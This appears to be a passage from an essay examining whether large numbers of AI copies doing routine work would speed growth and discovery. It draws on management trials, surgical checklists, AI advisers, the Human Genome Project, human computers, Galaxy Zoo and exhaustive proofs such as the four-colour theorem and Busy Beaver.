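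They also asked why the firms had not already adopted such profitable practices. In about 15% of cases, the owners had never heard of them. In over 45%, they had heard of a practice but wrongly believed that it would not pay. Many said their quality was already too good to need recording. Telling them otherwise did not change their minds quickly, so the consultants would service a few trial looms, show that this was profitable, and only then extend it to the rest of the factory. Even convinced owners often took months to act, since they already worked 68 hours a week.

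AI copies could do much of what the consultants introduced, such as logging defects, tracking stocks and charting breakdowns. The trial also suggests that routine record-keeping can help when owners do not trust their managers. Once owners could see daily figures, plant managers could no longer steal yarn unnoticed, so owners let them make more decisions, even though the consultants had not suggested it.

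But the trial also shows why well-managed firms did not drive out badly managed ones. Owners gave important jobs only to relatives because Indian courts were too slow to punish dishonest managers. A firm's size correlated much more strongly with the number of the leading director's brothers and sons (0.69) than with the quality of its management (0.22). A 50% tariff on imported fabric also kept out Chinese competitors. More routine labor would not have changed the courts or the tariff.

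*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) found that, nine years after the trial, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the control plants. Many practices had spread to other plants owned by the same firm, but few had spread between firms. Two of the most common reasons for dropping a practice were that a manager had left and that directors lacked the time. AI copies would not leave, so they could keep the records going for years, but a director would still have to act on them.

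### Checklists in operating rooms

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist is easier to copy than a management system. It lists 19 things, such as the patient's identity and whether the patient has received antibiotics, for a surgical team to confirm aloud at three points in an operation. Reading it takes a few minutes and requires no extra staff.

In the first study of the surgical checklist to cover several countries, Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) followed about 7,700 patients at eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. After the hospitals introduced the checklist, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group, so other improvements at the hospitals might explain part of the change.

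David Urbach and colleagues (2014) then studied nearly all the hospitals that perform surgery in Ontario, Canada, after the province began to require public reports on checklist use. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* lists 109,341 patients in their study before the checklist and 106,360 after. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could be due to chance, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. If deaths had fallen by the same proportion as in the first study, the rate would have been 0.38%, with almost 300 fewer deaths than the Ontario hospitals recorded, and a study this large would have detected the difference.

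One explanation is that patients in Ontario were already safer, so the checklist had less to correct. Another, which the surgeon Lucian Leape argued for in a commentary published with the Ontario study, is that many teams ticked the boxes without doing what the items asked. Hospitals in the first study had volunteered and had local leaders who taught the checklist to their colleagues, while Ontario hospitals had to report that they used it.

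Later studies don't settle the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies, includes a study of 6,935 American patients whose hospitals combined the checklist with team training, monitoring and coaching. Infections fell from 24.1% to 11.5% in colorectal surgery, but the rate for all patients barely changed. Because the study compared seven kinds of surgery, there was about a 30% chance that at least one would show a statistically significant change by luck. The results suggest that training does not guarantee a gain either. *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist*, a survey of 172 health facilities in Ethiopia, linked use of the checklist to fewer deaths around surgery but not clearly to fewer infections. Better-run hospitals may be more likely to use the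 checklist, which could explain the link.

The difference between the first study's results and Ontario's probably has more to do with implementation than with checklists. The method was free, everyone involved had a copy, and labor was not scarce, so a million AI copies writing checklists for every known operation would not have helped Ontario much. A system that compared each patient's record with the checklist and warned the surgeon about a missing antibiotic might do more, if the surgeon was willing to stop and listen.

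### When an AI system gives the advice

An AI system can pass on best practice by advising people while they work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave an AI assistant to its customer support agents in stages. The assistant followed each text chat and suggested replies. Its developers had trained it on the company's past chats, paying particular attention to what the best agents did, so it suggested some of those agents' habits to everyone who used it.

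*The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026), testimony to a US Senate committee, summarizes the 2023 version of the study. Among 5,179 agents, the number of issues resolved per hour rose by 14% on average, and fewer agents quit. The increase was about 34% for novices and less skilled agents and very small for the most experienced, as we would expect if the assistant mainly spreads what the best agents already do, since those agents have little to learn from it.

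The support center was unusually well suited to spreading best practice. Everyone did the same job, and the company had a record of every chat and could quickly see which ones ended well. Suggestions appeared during the conversation, so nobody had to notice a problem and decide to ask for help.

An AI adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs had none of these advantages. Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2023) ran a trial with 640 small-business owners, some of whom could ask a GPT-4 assistant for business advice over WhatsApp. On average, access had no effect on business performance. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial did over 15% better with the assistant, and those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse. The weaker group seems to have asked about harder problems, where general advice is less useful and more likely to mislead.

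So the assistant narrowed the gap between strong and weak performers in the support center but widened it in Kenya. People who most need advice are often the least able to tell when it is wrong. In another experiment Rinehart cites, people who used an AI system on a business problem chosen to be too hard for it were 19% less likely to find the right answer.

In 2025, Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to test AI Consult, an assistant that read the clinician's notes during a visit without waiting for a question. It showed a green light if it found no problem, yellow for minor advice, and red for advice the clinician should consider before continuing. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, some to clinicians with the assistant and some to clinicians without it. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the notes judged that clinicians with the assistant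 made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

It is less clear how much patients benefited. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI was also testing its own product, and because the reviewers judged care from written notes, they may have given some credit for better note-taking.

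At first, clinicians often left the assistant's red warnings unresolved, so Penda had colleagues coach them and gave them feedback on how they responded. As in the textile plants, people on site had to do some persuading before the advice made much difference. Such persuading requires time from people the clinicians already trust, which AI copies cannot easily supply.

### Whether organizations set the pace

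Many economists and some computer scientists think practice lags behind what people know mainly because of such obstacles. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products from them, and getting those products into use. They expect the last step to limit how quickly AI has effects, because use can grow only as fast as people change their habits and organizations change their rules. They expect use to grow even more slowly in areas such as medicine, where mistakes can kill. On this view, the effects of AI will take decades to unfold, even if its abilities improve quickly.

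Electricity is their main precedent. According to Rinehart, American factories began to adopt electric power in the 1890s, but it did not overtake steam until about 1920, and the change was not complete until the 1940s. Factories were laid out around one large engine that drove every machine through belts. The largest gains came only when owners rearranged the whole factory to take advantage of separate electric motors.

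Rinehart's other example, the tractor, fits less well. Farmers in the Wheat Belt adopted tractors in the 1920s, two decades before they became common in the Corn Belt, mostly because early tractors suited only a few jobs. Farmers elsewhere had to wait for engineers to develop a more general design, rather than for farms to become better organized.

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, makes a related case about the whole economy in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* (2026). It starts with a study by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who analyzed four decades of data on American firms. They found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to and turn ideas into growth about as well as ever. This conflicts with an earlier finding by Nicholas Bloom and others that ideas are getting harder to find. Yet firms have grown more slowly, for reasons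 that affect all of them alike. EIG concludes that adding millions of AI geniuses might not produce a boom, because a shortage of ideas did not cause the slowdown.

The study by Fort and colleagues does not identify those reasons. EIG suggests some possible ones, including that ideas now spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, that slower workforce growth has led to fewer startups, and that big companies use political connections to fend off rivals. The evidence for slower spreading is that it would fit several other trends, such as rising market concentration. EIG also notes that other researchers found federal regulation alone could not explain the loss of dynamism.

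This argument is a stronger objection to a country of geniuses than to the claim about routine work. If leading firms are pulling away from the rest, there is more to gain from helping the rest catch up. The disagreement is over whether cheap labor would help them do so, and the trials suggest that it would remove some obstacles but not others.

| What kept a known method out of use | Where it appeared | Could abundant AI labor fix it? |
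|---|---|---|
| Managers had not heard of it | Indian textile firms | Yes, cheaply |
| Managers thought it would not pay | Indian textile firms | Partly, since someone has to prove it on their own machines |
| Managers had no time | Indian textile firms | Partly, since AI can keep records but not make every decision |
| Staff may have followed it only on paper | Ontario hospitals | Only if someone responds when AI finds a lapse |
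| Users could not tell good advice from bad | Kenyan businesses | Not by adding more advice of the same quality |
| Tariffs and weak courts protected bad firms | Indian textile firms | No |

Routine labor might help most through new firms, because a founder who could hire a thousand AI clerks for a month could build a company around best practice instead of persuading an old one to change. The delay may also be shorter than it was for electricity, since software is easier to rearrange than a belt-driven factory. But new firms would still need customers, permits and often buildings. The lack of startups is also one of the problems EIG describes, so the outcome depends partly on whether cheaper labor leads to more of them.

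Even where AI clearly speeds up individual tasks, Rinehart finds that its effects on whole firms have so far been more muted.

### Catching up once and growing for good

Even if people overcame these obstacles, the gain could happen only once, because a firm that has caught up with best practice can then improve only as fast as best practice itself. Rinehart borrows the terms "lightbulbs" and "microscopes" from economists at the Federal Reserve and elsewhere to describe this difference. Lightbulbs are inventions that raise the level of output as they spread but stop adding to growth once everyone has them. Microscopes make it easier to invent other things, so they may raise the growth rate permanently.

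Suppose best practice improves by 1.5% a year and the typical firm is 20 years behind it. The typical firm then produces 74% as much as the best firm with the same inputs, and its productivity also grows by 1.5% a year, since it adopts each improvement 20 years late. If AI copies cut the delay to 5 years over the course of a decade, the typical firm rises to 93% of best practice and produces 25% more than it otherwise would. Its productivity grows by about 3.8% a year during that decade and then by 1.5% a year again.

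The table compares this with a change that does nothing for laggards but makes best practice improve by 2% a year instead of 1.5%. For simplicity, the typical firm is assumed to benefit from the faster improvement immediately.

| Years from now | No change | Delay cut from 20 years to 5 | Best practice improves by 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 116 | 145 | 122 |
| 20 | 135 | 168 | 149 |
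| 50 | 211 | 263 | 269 |
| 100 | 443 | 554 | 724 |

Catching up is worth more for about 45 years, so it is the better choice for anyone who cares mostly about the next few decades. But it doesn't permanently raise the growth rate. Growth of 3.8% for ten years is well below Davidson's 30% threshold. It is also below the lower threshold set by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, which is three to five times normal productivity growth.

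Spreading known methods becomes more valuable if best practice starts to improve faster. If it improved by 10% a year, a firm 20 years behind would produce only 15% as much as the best firm, and one 5 years behind would produce 62% as much. Cutting the delay from 20 years to 5 would then multiply the typical firm's output by about four, instead of raising it by a quarter. So if AI sped up research, labor that helped firms adopt new methods would be worth much more than it is now.

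Catching up could also transform poor countries, even though it happens only once. If a country that produces a fifth as much per person as the richest countries closed the gap in 40 years, its output per person would grow about 4 percentage points a year faster than theirs over that period. For the people living there, the change would be on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

Existing best practice has spread before, at least in part, without AI. Hsieh and Klenow cite estimates that productivity in Chinese industry grew by 6.2% a year from 1993 to 2004, which would nearly double it in 11 years. They think better allocation of capital and labor may account for about a third of that growth. In Indian industry, productivity grew by only 0.3% a year from 1978 to 1993. Firms in both countries had decades of foreign methods to copy, so investment, trade and government policy probably explain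 more of the difference than how much either country could have learned.

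## Genome sequencing and human computers

Known methods can also produce new knowledge if enough people apply them for long enough. Biologists sequenced the human genome this way. Astronomers and mathematicians had been doing the same since the 1790s with teams of human computers, clerks who did calculations by hand before machines took over the work. These projects come closest to a historical test of the claim about routine labor.

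### How twenty centers read one genome

A genome is the complete sequence of an organism's DNA. The human one is about 3 billion bases, or chemical letters, long, but the machines of the 1990s could read only 500 to 600 letters at a time. The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, therefore broke DNA into pieces, read the pieces and put them back together:

1. Technicians broke human DNA into pieces of about 150,000 letters and put each into a bacterium, which copied the piece whenever it divided. The bacterium's descendants, all carrying the same piece, are called a clone.
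2. They cut the DNA from each clone with an enzyme and measured the lengths of the fragments. Clones with many fragments of the same length probably overlapped, so the centers could arrange them in order on a map.
3. From the map, they chose clones that covered the genome with as little overlap as possible.
4. They broke the DNA from each chosen clone into random fragments and read both the letters and their order by a method that Frederick Sanger's group had published in 1977.
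5. A computer joined fragments wherever the end of one matched the start of another.
6. Specialists filled the remaining gaps and settled doubtful letters.

In Sanger's method, a technician copies a DNA fragment many times in a mixture that contains a few labeled letters, altered so that copying stops wherever one is added. This produces copies of every length, and sorting them by length puts their final letters in order.

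Because the map showed where each clone belonged, twenty centers in six countries could each work on their own clones without waiting for the others. According to Genome Biology (2001), the map contained 29,298 overlapping clones, and the centers eventually read more than 1,000 letters a second, seven days a week. They agreed on a standard of fewer than one error in 10,000 letters, and checked it by using software that estimated how likely each letter was to be wrong and by comparing the places where clones overlapped.

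At 1,000 letters a second, reading the whole genome eight times would take about ten months. The project took 13 years, largely because researchers first had to build maps, practice on smaller genomes and make sequencing faster and cheaper. The Genomics Education Programme's *Human Genome Project* puts the project's cost at an estimated $2.9 billion. Oak Ridge National Laboratory explains that sequencing the human genome took only a small fraction of the familiar $3 billion figure, which also covered research on diseases, animals and new technology.

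Much of the routine work was physical. AI copies could have chosen clones from the map, checked the joins and decided many of the doubtful letters, but people would still have had to grow the bacteria and load the machines.

### Where the known method ran out

Sanger's method was well known in 1990, but sequencing a human genome with it would have been too expensive. At first, technicians read the letters by eye from bands on X-ray film. The Human Genome Project depended on engineers who built machines to sort and read the DNA fragments automatically, and on programmers who worked out how to assemble millions of reads.

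A private company, Celera Genomics, went further and skipped the map. In whole-genome shotgun sequencing, it broke the entire genome into random fragments and used computers to assemble them. Assembly is hard because about half of the human genome consists of sequences that occur in many places, and a short read from such a sequence could belong in any of those places. Celera therefore read both ends of longer fragments whose approximate length it knew. If one end lay in a unique sequence, the computer could calculate roughly where the other belonged.

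Weitzman reports in *The Celera paper* that the company's sequencing took nine months, using 300 automatic sequencers that produced 175,000 reads a day. Celera also used the public project's data, so its success doesn't show that the shotgun method would have worked as well without that data.

Both teams were unable to assemble some parts of the genome. If a repetitive stretch is longer than the fragments, reads from its different copies look alike, and no number of extra reads will show how they fit together. According to *The human genome is, at long last, complete* (2022), the last 8% took almost twice as long as the first 92%. Researchers finished it only after engineers built machines that could read tens of thousands of letters at once and the researchers themselves invented ways to place the repeats.

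New methods also caused most of the later fall in price. Sequencing a human genome cost roughly $100 million in 2001 and well under $1,000 two decades later. Improvements to Sanger's method lowered the cost about tenfold by 2007. The rest of the fall came after laboratories switched to machines that read millions of fragments at once. Sequencing a patient's genome became routine only after people had invented these methods.

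### Fewer genes and slow cures

The best-known surprise was how few genes humans have. *CHESS*, a catalog of human genes, notes that most estimates from the decade before the first drafts of the genome were between 50,000 and 100,000. In 2001, one team reported 31,000 genes and the other 26,588, plus about 12,000 with weak evidence. Later estimates fell to 24,000 in 2004, 20,500 in 2007 and 19,000 in 2014. The consortium that filled in the missing parts counted 19,969 protein-coding genes (Zimmer 2021), about as many as a millimeter-long roundworm has.

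So a mostly known method produced a result that few biologists expected. But the sequence doesn't mark where the genes are. Researchers brought the count down from about 30,000 to 20,000 by comparing the human genome with those of other species and by looking for the proteins themselves. It was also possible to learn that the old estimates were probably too high without reading the whole genome. *The Gene Guessing Game*, from 2000, extrapolated from chromosomes 21 and 22, about 2% of the genome, and got totals between 30,500 and 39,000. Neither chromosome was a reliable guide alone, since estimates from chromosome 21 went as low as 17,000 and those from chromosome 22 as high as 58,500.

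The medical benefits arrived more slowly than many people had hoped. When President Bill Clinton announced the draft in June 2000, he predicted that it would revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most diseases. Some benefits, such as tests that identify the cause of a child's rare disease, came fairly soon, but new treatments took longer.

Comparing genomes was largely routine work, but it was only one of several steps toward the first gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease. Biologists had known since the 1950s which fault in hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, causes the disease. Around 2007, researchers comparing many people's genomes found that some variants of a gene called BCL11A are associated with high levels of fetal hemoglobin, a form that people make before birth and that doesn't cause the disease. This suggested that turning the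 gene down in patients' blood-forming cells might help them. Doing so required a new gene-editing technique, CRISPR, which dates from 2012, and then years of clinical trials. Regulators in Britain and the United States approved the first treatment of this kind in late 2023, twenty years after the genome project ended.

### Arithmetic organized like a pin factory

In 1793, the French government asked the engineer Gaspard de Prony for new tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions. As part of the metric reform, France was dividing the right angle into 100 degrees instead of 90, so the old trigonometric tables were no use. *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre* (Roegel, 2011) describes how de Prony organized the work. De Prony said he got the idea from Adam Smith's account of a pin factory.

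He divided his staff into three groups. Five or six leading mathematicians, including Adrien-Marie Legendre, chose the formulas. A second group, who knew calculus, worked out starting values, prepared the worksheets and checked the results. The third and largest group only added and subtracted.

Addition was enough because of the method of differences. Suppose a clerk has to tabulate the squares of 100, 101, 102 and so on. The squares differ by 201, 203, 205, and these differences grow by 2 each time. Starting from 10,000, 201 and 2, the clerk adds 201 to get 10,201, adds 2 to 201 to get 203, and adds 203 to get 10,404. He can continue this way without ever multiplying. Logarithms and sines have no constant difference, but over a short range they are close to formulas that do, so the second group only had to supply new starting values every so often.

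De Prony later claimed to have employed 150 to 200 human computers. Roegel's search of the salary records suggests that there were never more than 20 or 25. That would have been enough, even though the job required about 400,000 values and the staff calculated each one twice. Roegel estimates that 16 people, each producing 100 correct values a day, could have finished in 500 days.

The computers finished around mid-1796, and their tables filled 17 large volumes. The state ran short of money and nobody ever printed the full tables, though smaller decimal tables appeared in 1801. A plan for Britain and France to publish the tables together also failed, probably because the British still divided the right angle into 90 degrees and would have had to redo the calculations. *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française* (2012) calls the tables a white elephant. De Prony's way of dividing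 the work had more influence than the tables themselves, partly because it inspired Charles Babbage, who designed machines to calculate tables.

The Mathematical Tables Project, which began in New York in 1938, had about twenty times as many workers. It was one of the US government's Depression-era jobs programs. Grier (1998), in *The Math Tables Project of the work projects administration*, notes that earlier computing offices had mostly used educated assistants who could work independently, while this one mass-produced calculations with unskilled labor.

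At its height, the project had 450 human computers and 12 mathematicians. *Prehistory*, from NIST, the US standards agency that grew out of the project's sponsor, explains how people with so little training could do the work. Most only added, fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two divided. They didn't understand negative numbers, so they wrote positive numbers in black pencil and negative ones in red. A sign on the wall told them to give another group any sum that mixed the two colors.

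Gertrude Blanch, the mathematician who planned the calculations, also relied largely on known methods. These were scattered across the astronomy, physics and engineering literature, so she sent assistants to search libraries and turned what they found into worksheets. The project published 28 volumes by Grier's count and 37 by NIST's. Two of them gave the logarithms of every whole number up to 100,000 to 16 decimal places. During the Second World War, the staff calculated navigation tables and did work for the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was for.

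One member of the National Academy of Sciences thought the money would be better spent on fellowships. He guessed that the cost of 450 workers would support about 30 mathematics students, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Mathematics for the Unemployed*. We can't know what those students would have discovered, but the project trained most of the people who wrote the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions*, which became one of the best-selling mathematics books ever.

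The project also tested a procedure that George Dantzig devised in 1947 for finding the best solution to problems with many constraints. The staff used it to work out how to feed a man adequately for the least money. The calculation took about 120 person-days, or roughly 13 working days for nine clerks. Their diet cost $39.69 a year, only 24 cents less than one that the economist George Stigler had found by informed guesswork. The exercise was valuable because it showed that the method worked, and companies now use it to plan production and transport.

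### Leavitt's stars and van Arkel's cloud

Edward Pickering employed more than 80 women at the Harvard College Observatory between 1877 and 1919, mainly to measure and classify stars on photographic plates. He assigned one of them, Henrietta Leavitt, to look for stars that changed in brightness in the Magellanic Clouds, two small galaxies near our own. She compared plates from different nights by eye and found 1,777 such stars.

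She noticed that the brighter ones took longer to complete a cycle. In 1912, Leavitt and Pickering showed in *Periods of 25 Variable Stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud* that this pattern was very regular for 25 stars of a type now called Cepheids. A star with a period three times as long was about 2.5 times as bright. As Koberlein explains in *Standard Variables*, Leavitt could assume that all the stars in the cloud were about equally far from us, so the ones that looked brighter really were brighter.

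Astronomers could now measure distances that they could not measure before. Two Cepheids with the same period give off about the same amount of light, so if one looks 100 times fainter, it is 10 times as far away. A year later, Ejnar Hertzsprung estimated the distances of some Cepheids in our own galaxy, which let astronomers convert these relative distances into actual ones. *The Legacy of Henrietta Leavitt* (2025) describes how this work led to Edwin Hubble's discovery in 1929 that the universe is expanding.

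Leavitt's discovery is good evidence that routine work can produce important new results, since she made it by measuring stars and comparing two columns of numbers. She needed the large catalog to find the few stars suitable for the comparison. But her instructions did not ask her to look for the pattern. She was a college graduate who had studied astronomy, and she saw that the pattern mattered.

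Galaxy Zoo gave similar work to the public. Computers were poor at telling spiral galaxies from the smoother elliptical ones, and a sky survey had photographed far more galaxies than astronomers could look at. Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2008) report in *Galaxy Zoo* that more than 100,000 volunteers sorted 893,212 objects into six categories in the website's first phase, making over 40 million classifications. At five seconds each, that would take one person working full time about 28 years. The volunteers agreed with professional astronomers more than 90% of the time in most comparisons, and their catalog of reliably classified galaxies was ten times as large as any before it. It included many red spirals, which astronomers who sorted galaxies by color would have missed.

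In 2007 the Dutch schoolteacher Hanny van Arkel saw an odd cloud beside a spiral galaxy that fitted none of the six categories. The closest was "Star/Don't Know". She asked the astronomers about it, and they observed it with other telescopes. The first paper on the cloud, *Galaxy Zoo* (2009), argued that a quasar, an extremely bright galactic center powered by a black hole, had lit the cloud and since faded. Others thought the quasar might still be shining, hidden from us by dust, an explanation that *Hanny's Voorwerp* (2011) also describes. *The History and Environment of a Faded Quasar* (Keel, Lintott and colleagues, 2012), which van Arkel coauthored, reports Hubble Space Telescope observations of the cloud.

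As with Jocelyn Bell's pulsar, a worker who looked only for the expected categories would have missed the cloud. The astronomers still had to get time on several telescopes to find out what it was.

### Mistakes that extra workers repeat

De Prony's staff did every calculation twice, in two separate groups. Blanch learned that even doing a calculation three times was not enough, because people who use the same method on the same problem tend to make the same mistakes. So she had the computers take differences between successive entries in the finished tables. If a clerk tabulating squares writes 170 instead of 169 for 13², the second differences around it become 3, 0 and 3 when they should all be 2, so anyone who can subtract can find the error without knowing the right answer.

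Galaxy Zoo collected an average of 38 votes per galaxy, enough to remove almost all careless mistakes. If each volunteer were wrong a fifth of the time, independently of the others, the majority would almost never be wrong. But if a fifth of the galaxies looked misleading to everybody, the majority would be wrong about those galaxies however many people voted. Lintott and colleagues also gave more weight to volunteers who usually agreed with the majority, but warned that this could not correct errors most people shared.

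One such error seemed to support another researcher's claim that spiral galaxies tend to turn in one direction. Among the galaxies on which at least 80% of the weighted votes agreed, anticlockwise spirals outnumbered clockwise ones by about 8%. The team then showed volunteers mirror images of some galaxies, which would have turned a real excess of anticlockwise spirals into an excess of clockwise ones. The test instead revealed a significant bias toward seeing anticlockwise arms.

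Copies of a single AI system are likely to share more mistakes than 38 strangers do, so asking more copies the same question may add little. Blanch's differences, the mirror images and the genome project's comparison of overlapping clones would work just as well on AI output. These checks are routine and take little work, but somebody has to find one that suits each problem, and many problems have none.

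### Who chose the work and who gained from it

Most of these projects mainly produced material for other people to use. The table also includes the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured protein structures. It began in 1971 with seven structures and had about 170,000 by 2020, when Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold 2.

| Work | Who chose the task | What others did with the results | Wait for a major payoff |
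|---|---|---|---|
| De Prony's tables | French government | Very little | Never came |
| Leavitt's measurements | The observatory's director | Measured distances to other galaxies | 17 years |
| Mathematical Tables Project | Its planners, with outside scientists and later the military | Looked up values they needed | Little or none |
| Protein Data Bank | Many separate laboratories | Trained AlphaFold | About 50 years |
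| Human Genome Project | Biologists and government agencies | Looked for the causes of disease | 20 years for sickle cell disease |
| Galaxy Zoo | A team of astronomers | Studied red spirals and the strange cloud | A year or two |

The people doing the routine work almost never chose the task. The Tables Project became useful soonest because engineers and physicists already knew which values they needed and what to do with them. The National Bureau of Standards (1945), which sponsored the project, says that the project's planners kept in touch with mathematicians, physicists and engineers when choosing functions to tabulate. De Prony's tables were made at least as carefully, but they lost their users.

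These examples probably make routine work look more productive than it is, because people remember the catalogs that led to discoveries. Harvard's plates produced Leavitt's law, and historians have less reason to write about the many observatories whose measurements led to nothing comparable. AI copies would make such failures cheap. If one catalog in a hundred led to a discovery, a funder could hardly justify paying for a hundred teams of clerks, but might well pay for a hundred teams of copies.

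The copies could have measured Leavitt's plates in days, which might have brought her paper forward by several years, since she had published a first list of stars in 1908. Most of the waiting would have remained, because Hubble would still have needed the 100-inch telescope on Mount Wilson, which astronomers began using in 1917, to pick out individual Cepheids in other galaxies.

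## Exhaustive computation and the results it produced

Exhaustive computation answers a question by checking every case. It requires no new observations, only a finite number of cases and a known way to settle each one. A clerk could have solved the Königsberg bridge problem this way, by trying every order of the bridges. Because the computer adds no ideas, exhaustive computation is the clearest test of whether a fully known procedure can give an answer nobody expected. But most of the famous searches would have been hopeless if people had not first thought of a way to reduce the number of cases.

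### Checkmate in 549 moves

An endgame database lists every position that can arise with a few given pieces left on a chessboard, along with the outcome if neither player makes a mistake. A program builds it backward from the end of the game:

1. It lists every legal position with those pieces and marks as lost each one in which the player to move is in checkmate.
2. It marks a position as won if the player to move can leave the opponent in a lost position.
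3. It marks a position as lost if every available move leaves the opponent in a won position.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no new marks appear. The unmarked positions are draws.

Anyone who knows the rules of chess could apply these steps to a single position. Working backward is the idea that makes the search feasible, since a program that looked ahead through hundreds of moves would face an astronomical number of possible games. Symmetry also reduces the work. Without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change a position's result, so the program can keep one king within 10 of the 64 squares.

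Since the nineteenth century, chess players had believed that two bishops could not usually beat a lone knight. In 1983 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, built a database which showed that the bishops usually can win, though it may take more than 60 moves. In 2012 researchers in Moscow finished databases of positions with seven pieces and found one in which a side can force checkmate in 549 moves, most of which even strong players can't explain.

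### Four colors

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring countries share a color. There are infinitely many maps, so they first had to reduce the problem to a finite list of cases.

Suppose some maps need five colors, and consider the smallest of them. If it had a country with only three neighbors, merging that country into a neighbor would give a smaller map, and four colors would be enough for it. When the country is restored, its neighbors use at most three colors, which leaves a fourth for it. Four colors would then be enough for the original map, so the smallest map that needs five colors can't contain such a country. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if an argument like this rules it out.

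Four colors are enough for every map if there is a list of arrangements of countries such that every map contains at least one of them and each is reducible, meaning that it can't appear in a smallest map needing five colors. In 1879 Alfred Kempe thought he had a very short list. Eleven years later Percy Heawood found a mistake in the case of a country with five neighbors. Appel and Haken replaced that case with nearly 2,000 larger arrangements, and a computer spent more than a thousand hours checking that each was reducible.

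The proof used Kempe's strategy and a known procedure for checking each arrangement. It was made possible by a method, built on earlier work by Heinrich Heesch, for constructing a complete list of arrangements that were all small enough to check. The answer surprised few people, since mathematicians had long expected four colors to be enough, but many were disturbed that nobody could read the whole proof. In 2005, Georges Gonthier removed most of the remaining doubt by checking a later version, with 633 arrangements, using a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step.

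### A puzzle with five numbers and one with 7,825

One puzzle is to split the numbers 1 to 5 into two groups so that neither group contains two numbers and their sum. The two numbers may be the same, so 1 and 2 can't be in the same group, because 1 + 1 = 2.

There are 32 ways to split the numbers, but the colors are interchangeable, so we can call 1 red and ignore half of them. Since 1 + 1 = 2, the number 2 has to be blue. Since 2 + 2 = 4, the number 4 has to be red. Since 1 + 3 = 4, the number 3 has to be blue. Now 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, and it can't be blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. So no split works. (For the numbers 1 to 4, red 1 and 4 with blue 2 and 3 works.)

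The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem has the same form, with squares in place of sums. It asks whether the whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for the answer. The question was open until Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that a split exists for the numbers 1 to 7,824 but not for 1 to 7,825. No split of all the whole numbers is therefore possible, because it would include a split of the first 7,825.

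The first 7,825 numbers have about 10^2355 possible splits. Heule and colleagues reduced the work in three ways:

- If a number belongs to only one triple, they could ignore that triple, because the number can go last into whichever group keeps the triple apart. Repeating this left 3,745 numbers.
- They put 2,520, the number that occurs in the most triples, into the first group, which halved the work as it did for 1 in the small puzzle.
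- A program then chose which numbers to place next, preferring those that forced many others. This produced a million separate subproblems, which a standard solver could finish independently.

Engineers already used such solvers to check the designs of computer chips. The new part was mainly the rule for choosing numbers. With the solver's usual rule, Heule and colleagues estimated that the job would take 300,000 processor hours. After Heule adjusted the rule by hand, which some people would call routine work, it took 35,000 hours, or about two days on 800 processors.

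The last step is as simple as in the small puzzle. In every valid split of the numbers up to 7,824, 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group, and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. But 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², so 7,825 can't go in either group. A reader can check both sums by hand, but showing that every valid split separates the four numbers this way takes a computer.

The full proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which other people can reconstruct it. Regenerating and checking the proof takes about 29,000 processor hours. A computer can confirm a valid split of the first 7,824 numbers in a second, so checking that a split works takes far less computation than checking the proof that none exists for a longer list. Heule and colleagues don't know whether a proof that people could read exists.

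### Machines that never stop

In the Busy Beaver problem, the known procedure covers almost every case. The problem concerns Turing machines, simple imaginary computers that move along an endless tape of zeros and ones. A machine with five states has a table of ten instructions, one for each combination of a state and a symbol. Each instruction tells the machine either to stop or what to write, which way to move and which state to enter. The fifth Busy Beaver number is the most steps such a machine can take on a blank tape before it stops.

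*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that the value is 47,176,870 steps. Their online collaboration announced the result in 2024. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine that runs for this many steps in 1989, and the hard part was proving that no five-state machine runs longer and then stops.

Each of the ten instructions has 21 possibilities, which makes about 17 trillion machines. The collaboration used an older technique that filled in an instruction only when the running machine reached it, so machines that differ only in instructions they never use counted as one. That left 181,385,789 machines, which a computer can run easily.

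Running a machine can't show that it will never stop, however, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can decide this for all machines. The contributors wrote programs that recognize particular kinds of endless behavior, such as a machine that repeats the same steps farther and farther along the tape. These programs settled nearly all the machines, but people had to invent methods to prove the last dozen or so, even though the list of cases was complete and quite short.

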